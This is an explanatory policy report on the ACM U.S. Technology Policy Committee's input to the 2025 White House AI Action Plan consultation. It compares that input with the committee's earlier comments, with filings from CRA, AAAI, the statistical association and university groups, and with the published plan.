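# ACM's U.S. Technology Policy Committee and the 2025 AI Action Plan consultation

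## What did the White House ask, and who answered for ACM?

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what to include in a national plan for artificial intelligence (AI). It received more than 10,000 responses, including one from the U.S. Technology Policy Committee (USTPC) of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international scientific and educational society for computing. The committee's response covered trustworthy AI, meaning AI that meets stated requirements such as reliability, safety, privacy and fairness. It also covered federal research funding, evaluation (testing AI systems by a defined method) and technical standards (agreed written specifications that makers and testers can follow). The White House published the plan, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", on July 23, 2025.

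### From the executive order to the published comments

Donald Trump took office on January 20, 2025 and on the same day revoked Executive Order 14110, Joe Biden's October 2023 order on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its policy section, a single sentence, makes it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump's top advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security had 180 days to deliver an action plan for achieving this. The plan came out on July 23, one day after the deadline.

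The order also required the same three officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's revoked order, and required the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how the government uses and buys AI. Medsker (2024), in *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report of the ACM U.S. Technology Policy Committee*, lists a response that USTPC sent OMB about one of them in December 2023, when it was still a draft. By the time the administration asked the public for ideas, it had already set its aim and begun to dismantle the previous policy, though respondents could still argue about the means.

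The invitation followed on February 6, in the Federal Register's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025). An agency uses a request for information (RFI) to gather comments before it decides on a policy. It does not have to reply to them, although with a proposed binding rule it generally has to answer the significant comments when it issues the final version. The only promise in this RFI was that comments "will be taken into consideration".

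Officials said the plan would set out the priority actions needed to keep American dominance in AI and would make sure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" did not hold back private companies. In the background section of the notice, they used the same language about Biden's order, citing it as an example of government requirements that had hampered innovation. Respondents who wanted new federal duties for AI developers were therefore writing to officials who had just described the previous requirements as burdensome.

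The list of suggested topics was much wider than that framing. Its roughly twenty entries included chips, data centres, energy, open-source development, copyright and other intellectual property, procurement, education and export controls, and respondents could add their own. Several were natural topics for a society of computing professionals: research and development, "technical and safety standards", cybersecurity, data privacy, and the "explainability and assurance of AI model outputs", which comes closest to evaluation. The word "trustworthy" appears only once in the notice, in the title of the order that Trump had revoked.

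Each person or institution could send one response of at most fifteen pages, by email or post, before midnight on March 15. OSTP, the White House science office behind the request, encouraged respondents to propose concrete policy actions rather than make general remarks. Each response had to include a statement allowing the government to reuse its contents "without attribution". That condition makes influence hard to trace, because the plan could contain uncredited text from any filing, and a resemblance to one filing might equally come from another respondent who made the same suggestion.

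The deadline came 37 days after the notice, a little over five weeks. The White House (2025) gave the period as seven weeks in its press release on the comments, which fits only if the count starts from the January executive order.

On April 24, NITRD (2025), the federal programme that coordinates agencies' research on computing and networking, published 10,068 comments. A smaller total, 8,755, appeared in March in Mintz's *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's report from the week after the deadline, when the public could read only the comments that respondents had released themselves. The difference is a little odd because the larger total is what remained after NITRD removed duplicates and submissions that did not address the request, as it explains in its archive, *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*. The most likely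 explanation is that officials were still processing responses when the March figure came out, but neither Mintz nor NITRD explains the gap. The April total is safer to use because it counts documents that anyone can open.

Even so, it is a poor guide to how many people discussed the subjects in ACM's filing. When IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, went through the comments, it attributed about 755, roughly one in thirteen, to companies, nonprofits, state and local governments, professional and scientific associations, and academics. Individuals wrote the rest, more than 9,000, and nearly all of them raised the use of copyrighted work to train AI models. USTPC's filing belongs with the 755, so it makes sense to compare it with those.

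On April 29 NITRD opened another consultation, on rewriting the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which sets priorities for federally funded AI research over the following three to five years. It said officials would also consider the responses already submitted for the Action Plan. The Strategic Plan could therefore matter as much as the Action Plan for a filing with a section on research funding.

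Neither the comments nor the Action Plan is legally binding; as IAPP points out, the plan is advisory. Federal agencies did have to follow the three executive orders that Trump issued alongside it, within the limits of presidential power. The plan's other recommendations depend on agencies to act on them and Congress to fund them.

### The federal bodies involved

Four federal names come up repeatedly in the consultation and in the responses to it.

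The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology. It led the work on the Action Plan and oversees its implementation, according to the House Science Committee's charter for a hearing on the plan (2026). OSTP had no confirmed director during the public comment period. Michael Kratsios won confirmation as director on March 25, ten days after the period closed. The plan incorporates feedback from the comments, according to the charter, which does not identify which comments changed anything.

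The National Science Foundation (NSF) is a main federal funder of academic computing research. The RFI appeared under its name because NSF submitted the notice to the Federal Register on behalf of NITRD's coordination office, which was acting for OSTP.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the federal agency for measurement and voluntary technical standards. Its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems, came up often in the organisations' comments. IAPP found that a significant number of the organisations favoured continuing the framework, and some also wanted to make NIST an independent regulator. NIST does not currently regulate anyone, and its standards take effect mostly when companies adopt them or when a law or contract refers to them.

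The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers computing power, data and models. NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024. It is meant to let people in universities and small organisations do work that needs equipment they could not otherwise afford.

### ACM and its policy committee

ACM is a nonprofit that describes itself as the world's largest educational and scientific computing society. It has about 100,000 members, more than half of them in the United States, according to *Comments in Response to RFI* (2022), an earlier USTPC filing on the government's plan for AI research. Policy is a small part of its work. A global Technology Policy Council oversees two regional committees, for the United States and Europe, and publishes short technical bulletins called TechBriefs. Volunteers do the work with support from a few staff. The senior staff member, policy director Tom Romanoff,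 was previously at the Bipartisan Policy Center in Washington and was new when the RFI came out. ACM's *Premiere Computing Society Names Seasoned Technology Policy Strategist as Policy Director* (2025) announced his appointment on January 15, eight days before Trump signed the order.

USTPC's charter makes it the "focal point" for ACM's dealings with American government. Its remit seems to have shifted a little just before the consultation. In the annual report to June 2024, Medsker described it as covering all public policy on computing except education and workforce issues. ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Operating Procedures* (2025), dated January 9, 2025 and in force when the committee answered the RFI, contcontains no such exception and names state and local governments as well as the federal one. The lack of an exception could have mattered here, because OSTP wanted advice on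 education and workforce, among other topics.

The committee grew from more than 160 members in early 2022 to around 200 in mid-2024. Any ACM member in good standing can join with the chair's approval. Eight subcommittees do most of the work, on accessibility, AI and algorithms, digital governance, intellectual property, law, privacy, security and voting. The full committee meets online about four times a year and otherwise talks by mailing list.

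The committee routinely answers government requests. Medsker lists eleven policy documents for the year to June 2024. Nine were addressed to federal agencies, and six of the eleven have AI in their titles or named subjects. One of the nine, on national AI priorities, went to OSTP in July 2023, under the previous administration.

Under the January 2025 procedures, a subcommittee drafts the response to a consultation, the wider committee reviews it and comments, and the Executive Committee and ACM's management give final approval. The Executive Committee has five regular members: the chair, the vice chair, the immediate past chair and two members-at-large. Six more people sit on it because of the offices they hold, including ACM's president, chief executive and policy director. The procedures leave open whether those six vote. General members, who make up most of the committee's 200 members,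 have no vote.

The filing is best read as the considered advice of a group of specialists, issued with ACM's permission, rather than as the view of ACM or its 100,000 members. USTPC has authority to take its own positions, and Medsker states that they reflect the committee's analysis and not necessarily ACM's. The committee does need management's approval to publish, so the filing's release shows that headquarters had no decisive objection to it. But allowing a document to be published is a weaker act than adopting it, and ACM's membership at large had no part in the decision.

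Larry Medsker chaired the committee in March 2025, and Jody Westby was vice chair. Their two-year terms began in September 2023, according to ACM's *Preeminent US Technology Policy Organization Announces New Leadership* (2023), and ACM's records list both in these posts from 2023 to 2025. Medsker is a physics research professor who has written on neural networks and co-edits the journal *AI and Ethics*. Westby, a lawyer who runs a cybersecurity consultancy, earlier worked for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and launched In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm. Jeremy Epstein, Medsker's predecessor, stayed on the Executive Committee as immediate past chair.

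It is less clear who chaired the subcommittee on AI and algorithms, the obvious place for such a response to start. The annual report names Jeanna Matthews as chair, while ACM's record of Matthews's posts lists Matthews as co-chair until 2025. ACM's undated list *Subcommittees and Chairs* names only Jonathan Smith. The two may have shared the job, or Smith may have taken over during the year.

An old ACM web page still lists James Hendler, a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, as the committee's chair. The news on the page is about the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2020 elections, so it dates from about five years before the filing and two chairs before Medsker.

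## What did the 2025 filing say, and how does it fit the committee's earlier advice?

A search found neither the text of USTPC's 2025 filing nor a reliable account of its recommendations, and the same is true of the comments the committee sent OSTP in July 2023. The 2025 filing may be in NITRD's archive of responses or on ACM's website. The website keeps the committee's documents from the current year and the previous four, according to ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Document Archive*, so a 2025 document should stay there until the end of 2029.

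The committee's comments from 2021 and 2022 touch on the same four subjects and show where it stood at the time, but they are weak evidence of what it asked for in 2025. Both predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and neither mentions generative AI. In 2023 the committee wrote about AI to the Food and Drug Administration, the Copyright Office, the State and Commerce Departments and OMB, as Medsker's list shows, and its views may well have changed in the process.

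### The NIST framework and the earlier comments

Two of the three earlier documents concern NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI. Congress asked for the framework in a law that took effect in January 2021, and NIST published the first full version two years later. It covers a system's whole life, from design to retirement, and divides the work into four functions. "Govern" means setting policies and assigning responsibility, and "map" means working out where a system will be used and what could go wrong there. "Measure" means testing and tracking those risks, and "manage" means deciding which of them to act on and how. Each function breaks down into more detailed outcomes, and an organisation or sector can write a "profile" that adapts them to its circumstances.

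ACM US Technology Policy Committee's *Comments in Response to RFI on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021) take up about a page, plus an attachment. USTPC submitted them in August 2021, before NIST had a draft of the framework. The committee agreed with NIST that developers should design and use AI in a trustworthy way, even though ethical values differ between societies. It recommended two ACM documents, the code of ethics and a 2017 statement on algorithms, and offered further help, but made no proposals about the framework's structure.

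NIST's concept paper of December 2021 drew much more pointed comments. NIST had invited reviewers from USTPC's membership, and seven people, six of them with roles in the committee, responded jointly in *Comments on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework December 2021 Concept Paper* (Baeza-Yates, Chen and colleagues). They wrote as individuals, so their comments are not a committee position.

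The committee's March 2022 comments went to OSTP, which was updating the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan. Jeanna Matthews was the lead author, and eight other members contributed.

### Trustworthy AI

The committee attached the 2017 statement to its comments in 2021 and 2022. The statement is about algorithms that make or inform decisions about people in areas such as lending, employment and health care. USTPC, which then had a different name, approved it, and ACM's European policy committee endorsed it a few months later.

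The argument starts from how hard it is to see inside such systems. An algorithm may be too complex to explain, an explanation may cost too much or give away trade secrets, and publishing the inputs may breach someone's privacy. Biased or mistaken results can then go unnoticed. The committee's answer was to hold an institution to the same standard whether a person or a program makes the decision, and it set out seven principles for doing so:

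- **Awareness:** everyone involved with a system should know about its possible biases and the harm they can do.
- **Access and redress:** regulators should encourage ways for people to question decisions that harm them and obtain redress.
- **Accountability:** an institution is responsible for its algorithms' decisions even if it cannot explain them in detail.
- **Explanation:** institutions are encouraged to explain both the general procedure and the particular decision.
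- **Data provenance:** builders should keep a description of how they collected the training data and examine it for bias. Privacy or trade secrets can justify limiting who sees it.
- **Auditability:** institutions should record models, data and decisions so that auditors can examine them when someone suspects harm.
- **Validation and testing:** institutions should test their models rigorously and routinely, including for discrimination, and preferably publish the results.

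Accountability matters most here because it makes institutions responsible even for decisions they cannot explain. Otherwise, an institution could avoid responsibility by buying a system that nobody understands.

The principles are loose as requests to government, though. Only one of the seven mentions regulators, and their only role in it is to offer encouragement. In 2021 the committee only commended the statement to NIST's attention, which called for nothing more than reading it.

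ACM's March 2022 comments were more definite. The committee wanted the research plan to adopt the broadest possible definition of AI, including any kind of automated decision-making. It argued that the ethical and safety problems are much the same however complex the algorithm is. Someone wrongly refused a loan is no better off if the decision came from a simple scoring formula rather than a neural network. But such a broad definition would also subject a lot of ordinary software to whatever duties the government attaches to the term. The committee's other main proposal, to match the demands on a system to its impact, would have eased that problem.

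Baeza-Yates and colleagues wanted the same wide definition in NIST's framework. They also asked for requirements to involve affected communities in identifying a system's risks. NIST had named people who might be harmed as one of the framework's audiences, but the contributors wanted them more directly involved.

### Federal research funding

Of the three documents, only the March 2022 comments deal with federal research priorities. The committee supported all eight strategies in the existing 2019 plan and asked for particular attention to two: the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI, and the safety and security of AI systems. It considered research on "accountable AI system design" especially important because systems that meet those aims are difficult to build.

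The committee named no sum, programme or agency budget. That makes it hard to check whether the request has been met, since almost any plan with a chapter on ethics could be said to meet it. The request is also incomplete as advice on spending, because more emphasis on two strategies means either more money overall or less for the other six, and the committee did not say which it wanted.

### Evaluation

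The committee was more specific about evaluation. It wanted the research plan to rank systems by their impact on individuals and society, with stricter testing, documentation and explanation for the higher tiers. Systems that affect human life and liberty would need audit trails, studies of past failures, and independent verification and validation, in which someone other than the developer checks that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose. The committee wanted the same for systems used in hiring, housing, credit and allocating public resources.

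A system's tier would not depend on the algorithm's complexity or the company's size. Biden's 2023 order, by contrast, required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government, and it identified those models by the computing power used to train them. A small program that decides who gets bail would rank high on the committee's scale but fall far below the order's computing threshold.

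Anyone could check whether a later plan contained such tiers. But a research plan was an odd place to ask for them, because it cannot require a bank or an employer to have its software tested. That would take legislation, or a regulator that already has authority over lending or hiring. OSTP could have promoted research into how to do the testing, but the committee asked for more than that.

Baeza-Yates and colleagues recommended similar tiers to NIST, but they also wanted to factor in the number of people affected, so that a system with a million customers would need more safeguards than one with few. They asked NIST to look for ways to encourage outside testing of systems already in use, especially for errors that affect particular people or groups.

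They also raised harms that build up slowly, such as a media recommender polarising a person's beliefs over several years. No single recommendation does much damage, so a test before release would probably miss the harm. They suggested that NIST offer guidance for cases where measuring the risk is not feasible, but did not propose any themselves.

The contributors also agreed with NIST that risk management should consider catastrophic outcomes and the alignment of "ever more powerful advanced AI systems", meaning whether they do what people intend. None of their detailed proposals is specifically about either issue. The tiers, audits and redress procedures are designed for systems that make decisions about individuals, and it is not obvious how well they would work for catastrophic risks or alignment.

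### Technical standards

Baeza-Yates and colleagues doubted that a voluntary framework would be enough to create trust. They argued that market forces will often fail to control the risks that automated decision systems pose to other people, because organisations often adopt these systems for efficiency, and managing the risks is costly and slows them down. Users cannot easily inspect a system, just as they cannot easily check the safety of a medicine, so they thought government had to set standards for AI as it does for food and drugs.

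The contributors asked NIST for more prescriptive standards in the highest tiers, covering testing, audits, data records and redress. NIST could write such standards but could not make companies follow them. The contributors seem to have expected this difficulty, because they suggested as a fallback that organisations could disclose which of their tier's conditions they had and had not met. Buyers could then compare organisations. But if disclosure were voluntary, the organisations with the worst records would have the least reason to take part.

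Some of their other requests were well within NIST's powers. They wanted standard ways to document how developers collect data, train a model and evaluate its performance. They also wanted NIST to address how to check components acquired from elsewhere. Developers often reuse datasets and models made for a different purpose, which diffuses responsibility for the result. This concern still applies, since so many products now run on a general-purpose model trained by another company.

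NIST's 2023 framework is voluntary and has no compulsory tiers. It addresses risks from third-party software and data, but that is not enough to show that these comments influenced it.

Three of the seven contributors, including Matthews, also worked on the committee's March 2022 comments. Those comments share the impact tiers and the broad definition of AI, but do not include the argument against relying on voluntary rules and market forces. The committee may not have accepted that argument, or the authors may have thought it out of place in a response about research.

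### What changed with the administration

OSTP asked the public a different question in 2025 than it had in 2023. In May 2023 it wanted help with a national strategy to "harness the benefits and mitigate the risks of AI", according to its notice in the Federal Register (2023). USTPC sent its comments on July 7, the day the consultation closed. Respondents who wrote about risk in 2023 were answering the question directly. The stated aims in 2025 were American dominance and fewer burdens on companies, so a respondent giving the same advice also had to explain how it would serve those aims.

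That step was easier for some of the committee's older positions than for others. The 2019 research plan, from Trump's first administration, already included the ethics and safety strategies that the committee singled out in 2022, so anyone asking for more research on those subjects in 2025 could have cited it. Mandatory independent testing and redress would have been much harder to argue for, because they place duties on companies whose burdens the new administration had promised to reduce.

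## How did other scientific bodies answer the same request?

The Computing Research Association (CRA) is the respondent most like ACM. It represents more than 270 academic and industrial computing research organisations in North America. *CRA's Response to the Request for Information* (Aiken, Allen and colleagues, 2025) set out the association's recommendations in four pages on March 14, the day before the deadline. Of its 22 authors, 19 listed a university or academic institute as their affiliation, and none listed a company. The other three worked for CRA or its Computing Community Consortium, an NSF-funded subcommittee that promotes new research.

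In 2025, CRA and AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, each responded separately. They had joined ACM and SIAM, a society of applied mathematicians, in a single response to an earlier federal request about AI (AAAI, ACM, CRA and SIAM, 2018).

AAAI, a society of more than 8,000 people who work on AI in universities, government and industry, submitted its *AI Action Plan RFI Response* (2025). Two specialist committees helped prepare the American Statistical Association's *ASA Response to the OSTP Request for Information* (2025). Eleven days after the date on the ASA response, Pierson (2025) shared it with members in *ASA responds to White House Office of Science and Technology Office* and invited their thoughts.

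The other three respondents speak for institutions. Hourihan (2025) wrote *Comments in response to 90 FR 9088* for the Association of American Universities (AAU), whose 71 members are research universities in the United States and Canada. The Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation (CASC), which represents universities and computing centres, summarised its response in one paragraph (CASC, 2025), so its full letter may cover more. The American Council on Education and 27 other higher-education associations signed a joint letter. EDUCAUSE, a signatory that specialises in technology for colleges, published an account of it.

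### Trustworthy AI

CRA wanted AI systems to be trustworthy, reliable, safe and understandable, especially in areas like health care and law. Aiken and colleagues cited Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in his first term. That let them ask for trustworthy AI without defending Biden's policy, although the order covers only AI that federal agencies use and CRA's concern was much wider. Six days later, the Computing Community Consortium's summary of the response for other researchers left out the order and described the goal as AI "aligned with human values".

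Other respondents also appealed to Trump's first term. AAAI recalled that his administration had awarded $140 million to seven AI research institutes, and Hourihan mentioned the same programme. The statisticians noted that two of the data and computing projects they supported stemmed from laws from those years.

CRA's requests on trustworthiness were fairly mild. It asked for research on explainability, privacy, safety and security, and for national guidelines and "dynamic, adaptive, intelligent governance (not mere regulations)". CRA did not explain what that governance would involve, and officials with very different views could have agreed to it.

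The American Statistical Association argued that consumers and businesses will naturally choose AI tools that are fair, transparent and accountable, giving companies that follow good statistical practice a competitive edge. Baeza-Yates and colleagues had taken nearly the opposite view three years earlier, when they told NIST they doubted that market forces would control the risks.

The disagreement is mainly about whether buyers can tell a good system from a bad one. The statisticians partly addressed this, since they also wanted the government to encourage developers to publish how they check their data and models. But publication would be voluntary, and even full publication would do little for someone who never chose the product, such as a job applicant rejected by an employer's software.

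The joint letter's discussion of trust focused mostly on students. The associations asked the government to respect the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, which restricts the disclosure of student records, and to make no exceptions for AI. They also wanted AI providers to protect applicants from false or misleading information about colleges. In an EDUCAUSE survey that the letter cites, 90% of respondents were greatly or somewhat concerned about the use of data without consent.

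None of the five full responses asked for a general way for people to challenge automated decisions and obtain redress, one of the principles USTPC attached to its comments in 2021 and 2022. CASC's summary does not mention one either.

### Federal research funding

CRA's first request was for research funding. Aiken and colleagues argued that companies tend to work on incremental improvements and products, while universities can explore ideas that may take ten years or more to produce results. Since nobody can predict the next breakthrough, they wanted the government to fund a broad range of basic research. Their main evidence was the National Research Council's "Tire Tracks" chart, which shows university research preceding products and markets in American information technology.

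CRA draws too sharp a contrast between companies and universities for AI. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017. CRA did acknowledge that the two kinds of research complement each other, and its case for public funding requires only that companies do less basic research than the country needs.

AAAI made a similar argument from the history of neural networks. In the 1980s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded work by Geoffrey Hinton and others on the methods that underlie deep learning. The methods performed poorly at the time and only became powerful once computers improved. AAAI concluded that the government should fund many approaches to AI, including unpopular ones. Its appendix gives three more cases, including DARPA's driverless-car competitions of 2004 to 2007 and a DARPA project that led to Apple's Siri. AAAI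 overstates one of these cases by calling reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) the central mechanism for building language models. Developers first train those models to predict text and mostly use reinforcement learning afterwards.

These histories show that public research can produce very large benefits. They are weaker evidence for a larger budget, because both CRA and AAAI picked successes and left out projects that failed. Neither named a sum or suggested what the government should cut to pay for the increase.

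The most common request was for NAIRR, the research computing programme. CRA wanted full funding for it "without delay", and CASC wanted the government to implement it fully. AAAI asked for support for the programme and publicity about its benefits. Hourihan was the most specific, asking the administration to expand support in its fiscal year 2026 budget request and to seek a law authorising the programme.

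Hourihan also acknowledged that universities have far less computing power than the big AI companies, but said that many models for a particular science may need less than the most advanced general models do. AAU therefore proposed a mixed network of company data centres, Energy Department supercomputers and university machines, modelled on ARPANET, the government-funded forerunner of the internet. This would be much cheaper than trying to match the companies.

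The statisticians' interest in NAIRR was narrower. They wanted it to keep working with the National Secure Data Service demonstration, a project to give researchers safe access to restricted government data. One of the joint projects is meant to produce a version of such data that AI researchers can use without exposing confidential information.

CRA also asked for full funding of FASST, an Energy Department initiative on AI for science and national security, and for a research programme on energy-efficient computing. It cited a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report that found data centres' electricity use had tripled in ten years and could reach 6.7 to 12 percent of the US total by 2028. More power stations would meet the demand without reducing it, so CRA wanted several agencies to fund work on better algorithms, hardware and training methods. Efficiency may save less electricity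 than this suggests, since people use more computing when it is cheaper. AAU made the same request more briefly. CASC's other priorities were regional research, domestic chip manufacturing, and research on how people work with AI.

The respondents differed over where talent for the workforce should come from. CRA wanted more undergraduate research places, so that more Americans would go on to doctorates, and retraining for people already in work. AAU asked for faster visa processing to attract researchers from abroad, a measure CRA did not mention. AAAI asked for graduate fellowships.

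In their joint letter, the associations requested money for educational technology, pilot projects on using AI in admissions, and help for colleges with few resources. They did not request support for basic AI research or NAIRR. They took much of the letter from comments they had sent to a Senate committee in 2023.

### Evaluation

CRA proposed a "tiered sandbox environment", a controlled setting in which developers would test AI systems before releasing them. Each tier would involve more complex tests than the last and would help measure a system's effects on individuals and the economy. The 2022 comments of the ACM U.S. Technology Policy Committee also used tiers, but to rank systems by their impact. CRA did not say whether a low-risk system could skip the later tiers, who would run the sandbox, whether developers would have to use it, or what would happen to a system that failed.

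The American Statistical Association gave more detail about methods, including the problem of overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data and badly in real use. A standard check is cross-validation. Developers divide their data into parts, train the model on all but one, test it on the part they left out, and repeat until they have tested it on every part. A model that has mostly memorised its examples will do badly on these tests. However, all the parts come from the same collection, so the check can miss problems that appear only in new conditions. A medical model could pass on one hospital's records and still fail at another with different patients or equipment.

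The association also wanted AI systems to report a confidence level with each prediction, and it proposed standard benchmarks for accuracy, fairness and uncertainty in each type of application. Fairness would be the hardest to standardize. A lender could aim for equal error rates across groups, or for risk scores that mean the same thing in every group, but it generally cannot achieve both when default rates differ between groups. Whoever sets the benchmark would have to decide which kind of fairness matters more, and statistics alone cannot settle that.

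AAAI wanted to strengthen an existing body, NIST's AI Safety Institute, which tested AI models. It asked for a larger budget and staff growth of 10 percent a year, which would roughly double the workforce in seven years. This is the only numerical target among the requests in the five full responses and CASC's summary. Even at that rate, the staff would grow slowly compared with how fast the systems it had to test were changing.

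AAU asked for research on testing, benchmarking and validation, but only for scientific models. That research would help a biologist who uses a model to predict a protein's shape, but not someone whose lender uses a model to assess loan applications.

### Technical standards

AAAI gave standards the most attention. It wanted NIST to lead on standards for developing AI securely, with advice from industry, universities, nonprofits, government agencies and other countries. Like the White House, it was wary of unnecessarily burdensome requirements, and it asked for standards that are feasible as well as secure. It also hoped the United States would align its AI policies with those of its allies.

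The statisticians wanted voluntary guidelines based on statistical quality assurance, the methods that manufacturers use to detect faults, but did not propose an agency to write the guidelines. CRA called for national guidelines but made no request about technical standards or NIST. AAU discussed standards only for access to anonymised federal data.

The table below compares the responses on the four subjects. A respondent marked "Silent" made no specific request, but did not necessarily oppose one. For USTPC's 2025 filing, only the subjects are known.

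| Respondent | Trustworthy AI | Federal research funding | Evaluation | Technical standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USTPC | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Aiken and colleagues, for CRA | Research and national guidelines | Basic research, NAIRR, FASST, efficient computing | Tiered testing before release | Silent |
| AAAI | Testing and guidelines through NIST | Yearly increases, NAIRR, fellowships | Larger AI Safety Institute | NIST to lead, with outside advice |
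| American Statistical Association | Voluntary openness about data and testing | Joint research, NAIRR's work on secure data | Standard statistical benchmarks | Voluntary guidelines |
| Hourihan, for AAU | Research on privacy-preserving methods | AI for science, NAIRR | Research on testing scientific models | Access to federal data only |
| CASC, summary only | Silent | NAIRR, regional research | Silent | Silent |
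| EDUCAUSE and other associations | Student privacy, accurate college information | Educational technology only | Pilot projects in colleges | Silent |

CRA, the statisticians and AAU seem to have chosen the subjects that mattered most to them. They had room to cover more, since OSTP allowed fifteen pages and CRA and the statisticians each used four and AAU five.

### Shared requests and the interests behind them

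All the respondents wanted federal support for the kind of work their members do. Five of the six supported NAIRR in some form, and five wanted more education or training. Nearly as many supported partnerships between universities and industry. No detailed proposal on evaluation or standards had comparable support.

The respondents' interests help explain this. CRA's academic members compete for federal research grants, and NSF funds the consortium that helped CRA with its response. CASC's members might both supply NAIRR's computing power and use it. In a later filing, CASC (2025) counted 108 universities and computing centres that provide computing services to researchers. Statistical benchmarks and training would create work for statisticians, and the colleges in the joint letter would benefit from grants for educational technology.

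Five endorsements of NAIRR from bodies whose members could benefit are weaker evidence of its value than five independent reviews would be. A request from AAU for less research money, or advice from CASC against building more computing capacity, would have been more telling. The requests could still be right. Companies tend to underinvest in basic research because competitors can use the results without paying, and people who run computing centres know a lot about what researchers lack.

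ACM's interest is less direct. Its members are individuals, including people in industry as well as academics who depend on federal grants. USTPC's volunteers could therefore ask for more research funding without asking for money for ACM itself, although some of them might benefit professionally.

The committee's list of subjects is not enough to establish whether it made any request in 2025 that nobody else made. Its 2022 comments asked for audit trails and independent verification for high-impact systems, a request that none of these responses closely matched. CRA came closest with its sandbox but did not ask for an outside check. If USTPC repeated that request in 2025, it asked for something that would cost companies money and bring its own members little, which is unusual among the requests here.

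## How does the Action Plan compare with what the committee asked for?

The White House's Action Plan has three pillars. The first is about innovation: cutting regulations, encouraging open models, getting more organisations to use AI, and supporting research and evaluation. The second is about infrastructure, mainly data centres, electricity, chip factories and cybersecurity. The third covers exports of American AI, export controls on chips, and security risks from the most advanced models. Each topic ends with a list of recommended actions, often with a lead agency but rarely with a date. The lists are in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in a Georgetown University archive of AI policy documents.

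Without the text of USTPC's 2025 filing, the closest substitutes for its recommendations are the committee's requests from August 2021 and March 2022, including the 2017 statement on algorithms.

### Trustworthy AI

In the Action Plan, the White House concedes that the inner workings of the most advanced AI systems are "poorly understood". It wants DARPA to lead a research programme with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models. The programme would cover interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control (keeping a system within limits even if it misbehaves) and robustness against inputs designed to fool it. The White House also proposes a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems.

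This is close to what the committee wanted in 2022, when it asked for particular attention to safety and security research, but the reasons are different. The administration is concerned that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, while the committee was thinking largely of people affected by automated decisions. The same research could help with both, since a method that traces an output back to its causes would be useful to a military commander and to someone refused a loan. However, the loan applicant benefits only if the lender has to explain its decision or chooses to, and the plan does not require lenders or anyone else to do so.

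The White House and the committee also mean different things by "bias". The White House wants the government to buy large language models only from developers whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias". The committee's 2017 statement was about errors and unfair treatment that affect particular people or groups. A hiring program could have no political slant and still reject qualified women more often than equally qualified men.

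The government has done more to carry out the plan's demand for neutral models than most of its other proposals. Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI" the day the plan was released, and in December 2025 OMB told agencies how to write the requirement into contracts. IAPP found that only a handful of the organisations that commented had made the subject a priority.

The White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The effect depends on how NIST does this. The 2023 framework treats managing harmful bias as part of trustworthy AI, and separately encourages organisations to have diverse teams work on risk. NIST could delete the language on diverse teams and keep the language on harmful bias. Removing fairness as well would contradict the statement the committee had recommended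 to NIST.

### Federal research funding

The plan supports NAIRR, the shared computing programme for researchers. Officials want companies to contribute more computing power, models and data to the pilot, and a "lean and sustainable" organisation to run it. Later in 2025, NSF invited proposals for a centre to take on that role.

They also hope to create a financial market for computing power. Buyers who need a lot of it often have to sign a long contract with a big cloud company. In a spot market, a university could buy a few weeks of computing at the current price, and in a forward market it could fix a price now for computing it will need next year. That would help researchers who have some money but cannot commit to a long contract, though it would do much less for those who have no grant.

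The Action Plan contains no dollar amounts for any of this. EDUCAUSE's *Trump AI Action Plan* describes it as relying on existing agencies and resources to meet new goals. The White House cannot appropriate money, however, so any amounts in the plan would have been requests to Congress.

Before it released the plan, the administration had asked to cut NSF's budget by 57 percent. In May 2025 it proposed about $3.9 billion for fiscal year 2026, down from about $9.1 billion. NSF had also cancelled more than a thousand existing grants that spring. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), a collection of short responses, the computer scientist Raj Korpan argued that cuts to NSF undermine the plan.

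The White House said the cuts would spare AI. Its budget proposal kept NSF's funding for AI and quantum information research at current levels and made the cuts elsewhere, including in climate research and the social sciences. That answers part of Korpan's objection, but AI research also depends on mathematics, statistics and the training of graduate students, and much of NSF's support for those is not classified as AI funding. The history of neural networks in AAAI's filing shows how hard it is to predict which research will matter.

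Congress mostly refused the cut. The spending law for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in January 2026, gave NSF $8.75 billion, more than twice the request and about 3 percent less than the year before. So the proposed budget is good evidence of the administration's priorities but not of what universities received.

The other research commitment is a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan. That April, NITRD's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* explained that the new plan would replace the Biden administration's 2023 strategy, which USTPC had tried to shape with its March 2022 comments. According to the summary in AGORA's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), the 2023 strategy gave priority to responsible AI, ethics and safety, so it included the two subjects the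 committee cared about most.

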